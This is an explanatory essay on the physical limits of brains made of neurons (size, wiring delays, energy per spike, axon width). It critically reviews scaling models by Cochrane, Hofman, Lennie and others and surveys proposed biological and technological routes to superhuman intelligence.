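# Physical limits on the human brain and the routes to superhuman intelligence through enhancement

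## Brains, intelligence and the proposed routes beyond the human range

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and its nerve cells, called neurons, exchange electrical and chemical signals. Its size, wiring, energy supply and the electrical noise in its cells all limit what it can compute. Some scientists argue that these limits leave little room for a brain made of neurons to become much more intelligent than ours. Others have proposed going beyond the human range by changing the genes that guide brain development, connecting brains to computers, or running a copy of a particular brain on a computer, which is known as whole-brain emulation. Writers on both sides often mean different things by "limit" and "intelligence".

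### How a neuron works

A neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals down a single longer fibre, the axon. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Signals arrive at synapses, the contacts through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Charged atoms flow through and slightly raise the voltage (an excitatory input) or slightly lower it (an inhibitory one). A single input rarely matters, but the neuron adds up inputs that arrive at different synapses at the same moment, and inputs that follow each other so closely that the effect of the earlier one has not yet faded.

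If the combined input raises the voltage near the start of the axon past a threshold, usually around −55 millivolts, more channels open, which raises the voltage further and opens still more. This produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input produces more spikes, not larger ones. The spike runs down the axon to the synapses at its far end, where the process starts again in other cells. Much of learning consists of changes in how strongly each synapse affects the receiving cell.

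Neurons are slow by the standards of electronics. A typical neuron peaks at around 200 spikes a second. The fastest axons carry a spike at about 120 metres per second, but most axons in the brain are far slower. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of the brain from front to back. This travel time is called the conduction delay.

Brain tissue comes in two main kinds. Grey matter consists mostly of cell bodies, synapses and short local wiring, and neurons combine their inputs there. White matter consists mostly of long axons that join distant regions. Its colour comes from myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds nerve impulses along the axons. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet on which reasoning, language and planning largely depend, is grey matter a few millimetres thick with a large mass of white matter beneath it. Because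 space inside the skull is limited, more of one kind of tissue leaves less room for the other.

### The human figures, and how firm they are

An average brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and runs on 15 to 25 watts, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a paper on linking brains to computer networks. At 20 watts, it uses about 410 kilocalories a day, or about a fifth of a 2,000-kilocalorie diet. This matches the usual statement, repeated in *The restless brain*, that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy. Hard thinking barely raises consumption, as the extra energy used when brain activity changes is often less than 5% of the resting level.

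The most famous figure is 86 billion neurons, and it is softer than its fame suggests. It comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. The researchers cut each brain into regions, dissolved the tissue with a detergent that spares the cell nuclei, stirred the result into an even soup, counted the nuclei in samples of it, and used an antibody to tell which nuclei belonged to neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out from the published mean, spread and range what the four counts must have been: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

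86.1 ± 3.182 × (8.1 / √4) billion,

or about 73 to 99 billion. The factor 3.182 is the value that statisticians use for a sample of four. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find, of five elderly women, averaged 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were also lighter (1,291 grams on average against 1,509), and scaling their count up in proportion would bring it to nearly 79 billion. But among the five women a heavier brain did not go with more neurons, so Goriely does not trust that correction.

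Christopher von Bartheld, who has written with Herculano-Houzel on the history of cell counting, replied in 2025 that nobody should expect one number for eight billion different brains, and that rough estimates are still useful. *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), a post about the dispute on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, relays his reply along with a list of factors that might affect the count, including age, sex, brain mass and early malnutrition. His reply seems fair, since an estimate of somewhere between 60 and 100 billion neurons is good enough to describe a brain. But it is less suitable for comparing species because, as Goriely notes, the counts for other animals rest on equally small samples.

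Most of these neurons have little to do with what people usually mean by thinking. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping to coordinate movement, has 10% of the brain's mass but about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the total, according to figures the database BioNumbers takes from the 2009 study. The cerebral cortex, which is nearly all neocortex in humans, has 82% of the mass, including its white matter, but only about 16 billion neurons, or 19%. The number of neurons in the cortex also varies a great deal between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study individuals differed by 100% or more.

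### What "intelligence" means

Psychologists measure human intelligence with batteries of short tests on tasks such as defining words, continuing number series, rotating shapes and recalling strings of digits. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single quantity behind it, the general factor or *g*, which summarises what performance on the different tests has in common. An IQ score is a practical stand-in for *g*. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people and convert each person's rank into a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ score shows how a person performed relative to others. A score of 145 is three standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 740 reaches.

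Biologists compare intelligence across species by looking at how many kinds of problem animals solve, how flexibly they behave, and whether they make tools or learn from one another. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) cites a meta-analysis of non-human primates in which absolute brain size predicted a species' cognitive ability better than brain size relative to body size. Comparisons between more distantly related animals are looser. A capuchin monkey with a 52-gram brain has a much richer behavioural repertoire than a capybara, a giant rodent, with a 75-gram brain. Macaques likewise outdo cows and horses, whose brains are four to five times larger. Herculano-Houzel calls this "anecdotally evident to any observer", and she is very likely right, but it is an observer's judgement rather than a measurement on a scale.

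The two measures do not combine into a single scale that runs from mouse to chimpanzee to average human to Einstein and beyond, with the distances between them given in IQ points. IQ is a rank with no natural zero, so a score of 150 is not one and a half times a score of 100. In a population of eight billion, the highest scorer would stand about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, at an IQ near 195, and a score above that would no longer describe anyone's rank among people.

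*g* summarises differences between people, so it does not capture what all people share. Everyone who takes a verbal reasoning test has language. Having language therefore explains none of the variation in their scores, although it may be the largest mental difference between a human and a chimpanzee. Likewise, whatever makes one person score 15 points above another need not be the sort of thing that separates species. When a geneticist predicts that an intervention would add 15 points, the prediction is only about where the child would rank among humans. It does not measure how much closer the child would be to a mind that exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.

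Writers on superhuman intelligence usually want something broader than either measure. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as parts of intelligence, and reserves the word "superintelligence" for a general intellect far better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". This definition provides no way to measure intelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticises Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, mainly for giving too little attention to what intelligence is.

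### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, the 2014 book distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice at any speed, much as humans can do things other animals cannot.

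The difference between increasing speed, the number of people and the quality of thinking depends on the task. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little earlier than one. It is hard even to say what a tenfold gain in quality would do, since there is no agreed way to multiply quality by a number.

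Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had already distinguished speed from quality in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a merely faster human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked readers to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought the dog's mind would have to be cleverly rewired to get anywhere. The example may prove less than it seems to, because a human can study, write things down and build on them in a way no dog does. Bostrom's answer likewise depends on what a mind can go on to do. His three forms of superintelligence differ in what he calls direct reach, the tasks each is good at as it stands, but they have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the other two. That is plausible only if better minds are possible and the first mind is good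 enough to work out how to build them.

The collective form needs problems that split into parts, and its members spend effort keeping one another informed. In the discussion under the reading group's summary, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, on his own count from four published lists, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. A physicist who had worked on graphene, and had done some of the easy experiments himself, replied that the easy ones come first and each later one is harder. The lists are also a problem, because people who compile great discoveries tend to pick the top few of each era however much other work was done. A count of this kind would look flat even if science were growing quickly. The figures are a reason not to expect output to rise in proportion to the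 number of minds, but they don't support much more than that.

### Three different limits

The claim that the brain is close to its limit can answer three different questions, and an argument that settles one may have no bearing on the other two.

Natural selection can develop the human brain further only through intermediate steps that each leave enough descendants. More brain tissue also requires more food and makes births more difficult. These limits can shift with conditions. Carl Sagan suggested that Caesarean sections and in vitro fertilisation might let humans evolve larger heads, while the geneticist Gerald Crabtree has argued that weaker selection is slowly lowering human intelligence. Neither view is generally accepted, and either change would take many generations.

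An engineer designing a biological brain can ignore the path that evolution had to follow, feed the brain more than a forager could, and combine gene variants that no ancestor carried together. The brain's material would still limit it. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec granted that designed humans could have better brains but pointed out that those brains would still consist of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. He expected a genetically engineered superhuman to be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

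The last question is how fast a mind could think on other hardware. In his book, Bostrom compares a neuron, which spikes 200 times a second, with a microprocessor, which runs at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. He also compares the speed of signals in an axon, 120 metres per second, with the speed of light. These ratios apply only to components. A computer must perform many operations to imitate each moment of a neuron's activity, so a copied mind would not think ten million times faster just because transistors switch that much faster.

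Arguments often shift from one of these questions to another. If a larger brain would have needed more food than our ancestors could find on the savannah, that explains why evolution stopped enlarging it, but it has little bearing on people with plentiful food. If thinner axons would fire at random, that limits genetic engineering as much as it limited evolution, but it does not limit computers. The speed of computer chips is also no evidence about what gene editing can do.

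### The routes and their early proponents

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the subject its founding definition. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good was writing about computers, but he thought that building one would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought, or both. Vinge later listed four ways to superhuman intelligence, and biology and human–computer interfaces were two of them. With Moravec's proposal and Bostrom's additions, the main routes are these:

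- Genetic change would select embryos or edit genomes so that people grow up with abler brains; Vinge included biological improvement of the intellect in his list, and Moravec considered genetic engineering and found it wanting.
- Treatment of living brains would use drugs, electrical stimulation or added cells to improve a brain that already exists; Bostrom's 2009 essay names drugs for memory, concentration and mental energy.
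- Brain-computer interfaces would link the nervous system to a computer; Vinge imagined connections so intimate that their users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent".
- Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a brain's internal causes in a computer model; in Moravec's version a robot surgeon replaces the brain with a simulation layer by layer while the patient stays awake.
- Networks and organisations would make groups of people cleverer than their members; Vinge thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might one day "wake up".
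- Artificial intelligence that does not copy the brain is the rival against which proponents measure all the others.

The routes lead to different forms of superintelligence. Genetic change and treatment are meant to improve the quality of individual minds, probably in modest steps, though a society with many such people might also gain collectively. Emulation offers speed first, and also numbers, because an owner can copy a program. The emulated mind would at first have the same quality as that of the person scanned. Interfaces are the hardest to classify. A fast link between brains might improve collective intelligence, while a link to a computer might add a faculty that no human has, or might only replace some typing.

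Vinge expected intelligence amplification, his name for the routes through networks and interfaces, to be much easier than pure artificial intelligence, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". But machine learning has since advanced far faster than any enhancement of people. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* defends the biological route for a different reason. It says that enhancing human cognition first may be the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, because wiser people would then build the machines, but that enhancement would not let humans keep up with them.

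## Calculations of how large and how densely wired a brain can be

Science journalist Douglas Fox set out the general case for a physical limit in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), arguing that every way of improving a brain made of neurons makes something else worse. Jan Karbowski, a computational neuroscientist, told him, "If you want to improve one thing, you screw up something else." Extra neurons make the brain bigger, which lengthens its axons and delays its signals. Thicker axons carry spikes faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the spike by only about 40%. Smaller neurons could sit closer together, but below a certain size electrical noise would set off spikes at random.

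Fox's example is the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew enough to keep the halves of a larger brain equally well connected, and its axons thickened enough to keep signal delays constant, it would push the halves so far apart that any gain would disappear.

This leaves open how large a brain could usefully get. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist whose work on noise Fox describes, doubted that there was a hard limit and thought "a law of diminishing returns" more likely. Researchers have tried to calculate where the returns run out using two models.

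### A brain that compares memories

In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick tried to calculate how much information a brain made of neurons could ever process. They define an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with memories of past ones. Its intelligence increases with the number of memories it can check in a given time and the amount of information its senses bring in. They count every synapse as one memory and ignore how cleverly the brain picks a response. So by their measure, a brain receiving a fixed amount of sensory information can become more intelligent only by having more synapses or by reaching them sooner.

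A signal reaches the synapses in steps. If each element links to I others, the signal reaches I elements after one step and I² after two. The number of steps it needs to reach all M of them is

P = log M / log I,

and the number of connecting paths is

N = I × M / 2.

Dense wiring reduces the number of steps a signal needs, and each step takes about 2 milliseconds at a synapse. But the paths take up space, so the brain's volume grows with N and its width with the cube root of N. Signals take longer to cross a wider brain. Cochrane and colleagues compare three brains, each with 10¹⁵ synapses and axons that carry spikes at 10 metres per second. The last two columns below apply their cube-root rule, starting from the normal brain.

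| Brain | Links per element (I) | Steps (P) | Time at synapses | Diameter as printed | Diameter by the rule | Time to cross by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 8 ms | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| Binary | 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.6 ms |
| Fully connected | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 460 m | 46 s |

The printed diameters do not follow from the rule. The binary brain has 5,000 times fewer paths than the normal one, so its diameter should be smaller by the cube root of 5,000, or about 17, which reduces it from 10 centimetres to 0.6. The fully connected brain has 10¹¹ times more paths, so it should be about 4,600 times wider, or 460 metres across. The error does not affect the main point, because a brain would be impractical at either 100 or 460 metres across, but it suggests that the paper's more precise percentages should be treated with caution.

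Cochrane and colleagues conclude that about 10,000 links is the ideal trade-off, because the time at synapses then roughly equals the time to cross the brain. But equal times don't give the shortest total, which under their own rule is just under 15 milliseconds with 1,000 links and between 17 and 18 with either 100 or 10,000. The calculation rules out the extremes but hardly distinguishes between wiring densities that differ a hundredfold.

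### Heat, blood and faster axons

Heat is a weak constraint on brain size. Cochrane and colleagues assume that the brain gives off 50 watts, at least twice the usual figure, and that blood carries the heat away. They model the blood vessels as a branching tree that gains a level each time the brain doubles in volume. Each new level requires extra pressure, but less than the one before, so however large the brain becomes, the total never exceeds 7.2 kilopascals, compared with the roughly 13 kilopascals a human heart supplies.

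Blood vessels also need room, and the share of the brain's volume they fill doubles each time its radius doubles. That share starts at a fourteenth, so after three doublings it reaches 57%. By then the tissue that does the processing has about 250 times its present volume, far more than the other constraints allow. According to measurements reported in *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization*, capillaries, the smallest vessels, fill only about 1.2% of grey matter in mammals of all sizes. This fits the model by Cochrane and colleagues but does not test it, because they also hold capillary density constant. In their calculation, large arteries and veins crowd out the other tissue.

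Faster axons would let signals reach more synapses per second, but Cochrane and colleagues find that the gain would be small. They estimate that doubling the speed would quadruple the volume of the axons and so of the brain. The brain would then be 1.59 times as wide (the cube root of four), and a signal moving twice as fast would cross it only about 1.26 times as quickly. Room for blood vessels cuts this gain of about 25% to 15%, and at eight times the volume performance falls by 12%. They seem to overestimate the space that blood vessels need, because they double the vessels' share each time the volume doubles, while in their own derivation the share doubles only when the volume grows eightfold.

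Their last step combines wiring density and axon speed in a single graph of processing power. The curve has a broad plateau, with the best brain at about twice the present human volume and the human brain "about 20-30% below the optimal". Yet they conclude that our brain is "within 10 - 20% of its absolute maximum". The lower figure might allow for injury, since they define this maximum as the point before anatomical or mental deficiencies set in, and they expect knocks to the head to harm a larger brain more. But they call such shocks the least important of their constraints and do not calculate their effect, so the 20–30% figure is better supported.

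They also argue that genetic engineering could not improve our information processing tenfold, because it would have to speed up axons and synapses, shorten spikes and improve the energy supply all at once. That seems right for a tenfold gain on their measure. A brain 20–30% below the optimum could still gain 25–43% by reaching it, though nobody knows how much that would raise IQ.

### Why most neurons have no direct connection

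The 460-metre brain is an extreme case of a problem every large network has. If each of U units has its own fibre to every other unit, the network needs U × (U − 1) fibres, which is 90 for ten units and 9,900 for a hundred.

Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, calculated how large a fully connected network could get before its delays became intolerable. They required only that the branches of any two neurons pass close enough to form a synapse. In a network of n neurons, the number of these meeting points grows as n², and so does the volume. The network's width and conduction delay therefore grow as n^(2/3). If signals may take about a millisecond, the network can have roughly 10,000 neurons, which is about the size of a cortical column, a small cylinder of neocortex whose neurons work closely together. If the whole human neocortex were wired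 this way, its delays would be several seconds.

Real brains avoid this with what mathematicians call small-world wiring, in which neighbours connect densely and a few long links keep everything else within a few steps. In Wen and Chklovskii's version, most neurons send one long axon to another region. If N such axons of length L and diameter D fill the brain, its volume V is about N × L × D². The average length L is about the cube root of V, so L works out at √N × D. The speed of a spike in an axon insulated with myelin is proportional to the diameter, say B × D, and the delay is

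T = L / (B × D) = √N / B.

With ten billion neurons and a B of 5 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter, the delay is about 20 milliseconds. For a mouse's neocortex, with ten million neurons, it is 0.6 milliseconds. These estimates are only to the nearest power of ten, but the difference between 20 milliseconds and several seconds is larger than that margin of error.

The axon's diameter cancels out of the formula. If every long axon doubles in width, the brain does too, and spikes travel twice as fast over twice the distance, so the delay stays the same. The 25% gain that Cochrane and colleagues found therefore disappears, because they let the brain grow without lengthening the axons inside it. A brain can still gain speed by thickening a few important axons and leaving the rest thin. The formula also implies that doubling the number of neurons would lengthen the average delay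 by about 40%, which is a significant slowdown but would not prevent a brain from growing that large.

Wen and Chklovskii use the same reasoning to explain why grey and white matter separate. Thick long-distance axons running through a local circuit push its neurons apart, which delays the signals between them. Thickening the local fibres cannot make up for this, because signal speed rises more slowly than fibre diameter. Moving most of the long axons into a separate layer keeps the local circuits compact.

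Folding also helps, because it packs a larger sheet of cortex into the same volume and shortens the fibres that join its parts. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, calculates that a mouse brain enlarged to human size without changing shape would have about 480 square centimetres of cortex, compared with about 2,000 in the human brain. Hofman also estimates that the human neocortex consists of modules that each connect to about a thousand others, so a signal between any two modules needs only about two steps.

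Even so, the neuroscientist J. L. Ringo argued in 1991 that as a brain grows, each neuron has to communicate directly with a smaller fraction of the others, because otherwise the wiring would take up most of the added volume. In 1994 he and his colleagues suggested that the two halves of a large brain specialise because signals take so long to cross between them.

Brain scans of primates are consistent with Ringo's argument. Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues collected scans of 14 primate species for *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (2021) and, where the scans allowed, traced the white-matter fibres. They divided each half of the cortex into 50 regions and calculated the share of pairs that were directly linked. This share fell from 52% in the galago, a small nocturnal primate, to between 31% and 37% in great apes, including humans. For each square centimetre of corpus callosum,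 a galago has 90 square centimetres of cortex, a chimpanzee 132 and a human 211. The wiring of the left and right halves also differed more in larger brains.

This way of tracing fibres misses some connections and detects others that do not exist, and several species were represented by only one animal each. The overall trend is still believable. But sparse wiring does not necessarily make a brain less intelligent, since humans had a much smaller share of long connections than chimpanzees.

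### Hofman's ceiling

Hofman's model starts from the amount of white matter that a larger brain needs, which it calculates using scaling laws (rules that give one quantity as a power of another). Across monkeys, apes and humans, he found that grey matter grows as brain volume to the power 0.985 and white matter as brain volume to the power 1.241. When brain volume doubles, grey matter almost doubles but white matter grows to 2.4 times its original volume. White matter makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of ours. In a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, Hofman predicts 1,470 cubic centimetres of white matter, or about half.

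He then subtracts the grey and white matter of the neocortex from the whole. The remainder is the space left for the cerebellum, the brainstem and everything else below the cortex. He does not print the multipliers in his two scaling laws, but he reports that this remainder peaks at 366 cubic centimetres in a brain of 3,575. That is enough to solve for them:

remainder = V − 0.503 × V^0.985 − 0.063 × V^1.241.

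At the peak, grey matter takes up 1,591 cubic centimetres and white matter 1,618. The formula leaves no remainder at about 8,700 cubic centimetres, close to Hofman's 8,750, so the multipliers are probably right.

Hofman takes the peak, which he rounds to 3,500 cubic centimetres, as the size at which a brain reaches its greatest processing capacity, but the subtraction does not measure processing. The neocortex keeps growing beyond the peak, and only the rest of the brain shrinks. Hofman supposes that such a brain would be worse at integrating its activity, which is possible but does not follow from the model.

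He also cites a limit from a 1984 model by Prothero and Sundsten. Fibres enter and leave each ridge of the folded cortex through an opening at its base, called the "gyral window". As the brain grows, the ridges multiply and narrow, and the total area of the openings reaches its maximum at a brain size of about 2,800 cubic centimetres. Above that size, the cortex would keep gaining surface while the total area of the openings shrank.

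### How far the ceiling moves

When one large number is subtracted from another and the result is small, a slight error in either can change the result substantially, as Hofman's figures show. His prediction of 1,470 cubic centimetres of white matter in a 3,000 cubic centimetre brain requires a multiplier of about 0.071, but the ceiling requires 0.063. Using 0.071 in the subtraction lowers the peak from 3,575 to about 2,100.

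The exponents matter even more. Zhang and Sejnowski proposed in 2000 that white matter in all mammals grows as roughly the 4/3 power of grey matter, as expected if brains use wiring economically. Later estimates for primates are lower. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) found 1.18 in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reported data on monkeys, apes and humans that gave about 1.17, and Ardesch and colleagues found 1.10. The table uses each value in Hofman's subtraction, keeping his grey-matter exponent and his proportions for a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres.

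| Growth of white matter with grey matter | Exponent | Brain volume at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sejnowski | 1.33 | 2,400 cm³ |
| Hofman | 1.26 | 3,600 cm³ |
| Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, primates | 1.18 | 8,400 cm³ |
| *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* | 1.17 | 11,700 cm³ |
| Ardesch and colleagues | 1.10 | 180,000 cm³ |

Data from primate brains do not fix the white-matter exponent precisely enough to place a ceiling at 3,500 cubic centimetres. Ardesch and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.21 for their exponent. At one end of that range the peak is at about 5,800 cubic centimetres, and at the other there is no peak. The studies also drew the tissue boundaries differently, so no single row of the table deserves much trust, and a brain of 180 litres is obviously not a serious prediction.

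The exponent also varies between groups of mammals. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues found that when the number of cortical neurons doubles, white matter roughly quadruples in rodents but only doubles in primates. In *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019) rejected a single white-matter law for all mammals. In their data, brains do not minimise wiring. The equation that predicts how much a cortex folds also predicts its ratio of grey to white matter, given how cortical thickness changes with size in that group of animals. A calculation based on rodents would have set severe limits on brains with many neurons, and primate brains exceed those limits.

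### "Nearly reached the limits"

Hofman concludes that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", as he had already argued in *Brain evolution in hominids* (2001). That is hard to reconcile with his ceiling of two to three times our brain volume. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about 2.5 million years, so by his figures brains could grow by nearly as much again before the returns turned negative.

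He may mean that the curve is flattening. In his model, a chimpanzee's brain of about 420 cubic centimetres has 31% of the maximum remainder and a human brain has 72% (Hofman himself says about two-thirds). Growing from chimpanzee to human size more than doubled the remainder, while growing from human size to the ceiling would add only about 40%. That is similar to the 25–43% left in Cochrane and colleagues' model. Hofman's curve shows the volume of tissue outside the neocortex, while Cochrane and colleagues count memory comparisons, and neither quantity has a known relation to reasoning ability. If either did measure intelligence, "nearly" would be an exaggeration, but not an absurd one.

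The two models are not fully independent, so their agreement that the best brain size is two to three times ours is only limited confirmation of either. Hofman describes the limits of intelligence in almost the same terms as Cochrane and colleagues, as a matter of comparing signals with as many memory states as possible in the least time, and he cites their 20–30% figure in support. He also relies on them for the claim that heat and energy supply would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

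Both models also cover only enlargements of a single design. Hofman assumes "constant design" and admits that new structures might evolve, or that existing areas might specialise further. Cochrane and colleagues leave out how the brain chooses a response, so they cannot rule out a brain of the same size that thinks better. The models give good reason to doubt that enlarging the present human brain, with everything else in proportion, would keep bringing benefits for long. They are much less relevant to a brain with different proportions or better-organised circuits.

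### Would a larger brain take too long to train?

A newer argument concerns learning instead of wiring. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) applies to brains the machine-learning rule that the computation needed to train an artificial neural network grows roughly as the square of its number of adjustable parameters, which play a part similar to that of synapses. If a normal brain takes 15 years to train, Gros reasons, a brain twice as large would take four times as long, or 60 years. Its owner would end up more capable than other people but might trail them for the first 40 or 50 years, because artificial networks make much of their progress late in training. Gros offers this as a hypothesis about why evolution did not double our brains, and notes that the brain's energy use may have been the reason instead.

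The weak step is converting computation into years. The quadratic rule covers all training resources, including the number of chips as well as the time. A doubled brain has twice as many synapses working at once, so it does twice as much computation each year. Four times the computation would then take 30 years rather than 60.

A larger brain also need not learn more slowly. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) presents a mathematical model of how neural networks improve with training, in which larger networks learn faster as long as networks of all sizes learn features in the same way. But as the available computation increases, the best training time grows faster than the best network size, and a large network trained on too few examples can memorise them without learning the general pattern. A larger brain may face a similar problem, since a child's experience is also limited.

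Differences between people provide a rough test of the quadratic rule. In each of the three studies of cortical neurons described earlier, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. If synapses increase in proportion to neurons, the rule implies that people with the most neurons would take at least twice as long to grow up as those with the fewest, even after allowing for the extra computation a larger brain does each year. Some of the variation is probably counting error, but under the rule even a much smaller variation would produce obvious differences in the length of childhood.

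## Measurements of the brain's energy use and electrical noise

A brain that cannot usefully grow might still do more with the neurons it has if they sent more spikes or if thinner axons let them pack closer together. The energy each spike uses limits how often neurons can fire, and random electrical noise limits how thin their axons can be.

### Where the energy goes

A resting neuron keeps sodium outside its membrane and potassium inside. Every spike and synaptic input lets some of these charged atoms through, and pumps in the membrane then push them back. Each pump cycle moves three sodium atoms out and two potassium atoms in, and uses one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells make from glucose and oxygen. About 400 miles of capillaries deliver the glucose and oxygen, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

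David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) added up the energy used by these processes in rodents. Spikes used 47% of the signalling energy, the currents they cause in receiving cells 34%, maintaining the resting voltage 13%, and recycling the chemical messenger glutamate 3%. Later recordings showed that spikes in mammals waste less energy than Attwell and Laughlin had assumed, so the 47% is probably too high.

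They also calculated that one extra spike per second in every cortical neuron would raise oxygen use by 145 millilitres an hour for each 100 grams of grey matter. At five ATP molecules per molecule of oxygen, that is about 5.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Going by the figures in BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage*, the neocortex uses 33 to 50 micromoles per gram per minute in total. So even if a rodent's cortex used all its ATP for signalling, its neurons could average only six to nine spikes a second.

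### From joules per spike to a firing rate

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) adapted this budget to the human neocortex. Human neurons have axons and dendrites about 2.5 times as long as a rodent's, and Lennie assumed an average of 17,500 synapses per neuron, half of which fail to respond to any given spike. One spike then uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. An ATP molecule yields roughly 8.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a human spike uses about 0.2 billionths of a joule.

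From measured glucose use, Lennie's cortex makes ATP worth about 4.7 watts. Half of that runs the pumps. Holding the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes about 1.8 watts, which leaves 0.54 watts for spikes. The pumps' share of the cost of one spike is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, and Lennie assumed 19 billion neurons, so the affordable average is

0.54 / (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second.

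That is one spike every six seconds. Neurons working on a task fire far faster, so most others must stay quiet. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the energy budget allows only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, and only if all the rest are silent.

The 0.54 watts is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either would change it a lot. Hofman's ceiling on brain size has the same weakness. If maintaining the resting voltage took 10% less energy, the firing rate that the energy supply allows would rise by a third. When Lennie changed five of the assumptions at once to favour a higher rate, it rose to 0.94. If the only change were that sending spikes along the fibres took no energy, the rate would be only about 0.27.

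As a rough check, brain scans show that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering display. Lennie estimates that this increase would let between one in 63 and one in 25 neurons fire strongly in one of the busiest parts of the brain. If 3% of the neurons in each working region were active, less than a tenth of the cortex could work at once. Lennie suggests that attention is partly a way of sharing out the brain's limited energy.

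In 2008 Samuel Wang and colleagues measured white-matter axons in mammals from shrews to whales and calculated that the neocortex could support at most 7 ± 2 spikes a second, averaged over all its axons. This is more than 40 times Lennie's figure, but Wang and colleagues based their calculation on the energy needed to carry spikes along axons, while over half the energy in Lennie's calculation is used at the synapses. If Lennie's cortex used all its ATP to carry spikes, and none for synapses, resting voltages or upkeep, it could sustain 3.2 spikes a second, which is within about a factor of two of Wang's figure. Both limits are far below the 200 spikes a second that a single neuron can reach.

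### Sending costs more than computing

William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the brain's energy use differently, separating what a neuron uses to combine its inputs from what it uses to send the result elsewhere. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, initially put the upper limit for computation at 0.2 watts. Their later analysis, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, lowered the figure to 0.1 watts and put long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

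In computer chips, too, moving information takes more energy than computing with it, and the gap is larger. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures showing that fetching two numbers from memory can take 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. If Levy and Calvert are right, reducing the energy neurons use to compute would save almost nothing. Larger savings would have to come from sending fewer spikes, sending them shorter distances, or using more efficient axons.

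### What a wider axon buys

The effect of width depends on whether the axon has an insulating sheath of myelin. In a bare axon, a spike has to recharge every stretch of membrane it passes, so the energy it uses is proportional to the membrane's area and therefore to the axon's width. The spike's speed grows only as the square root of the width, which is where Fox's 40% figure comes from.

In an axon insulated with myelin, the spike jumps between gaps in the myelin, and its speed is directly proportional to the axon's width, while its energy use hardly changes. Doubling the width doubles the membrane area, but the myelin is also twice as thick, which halves the charge stored on each patch of membrane. The gaps also double in circumference, but this is offset because they are twice as far apart.

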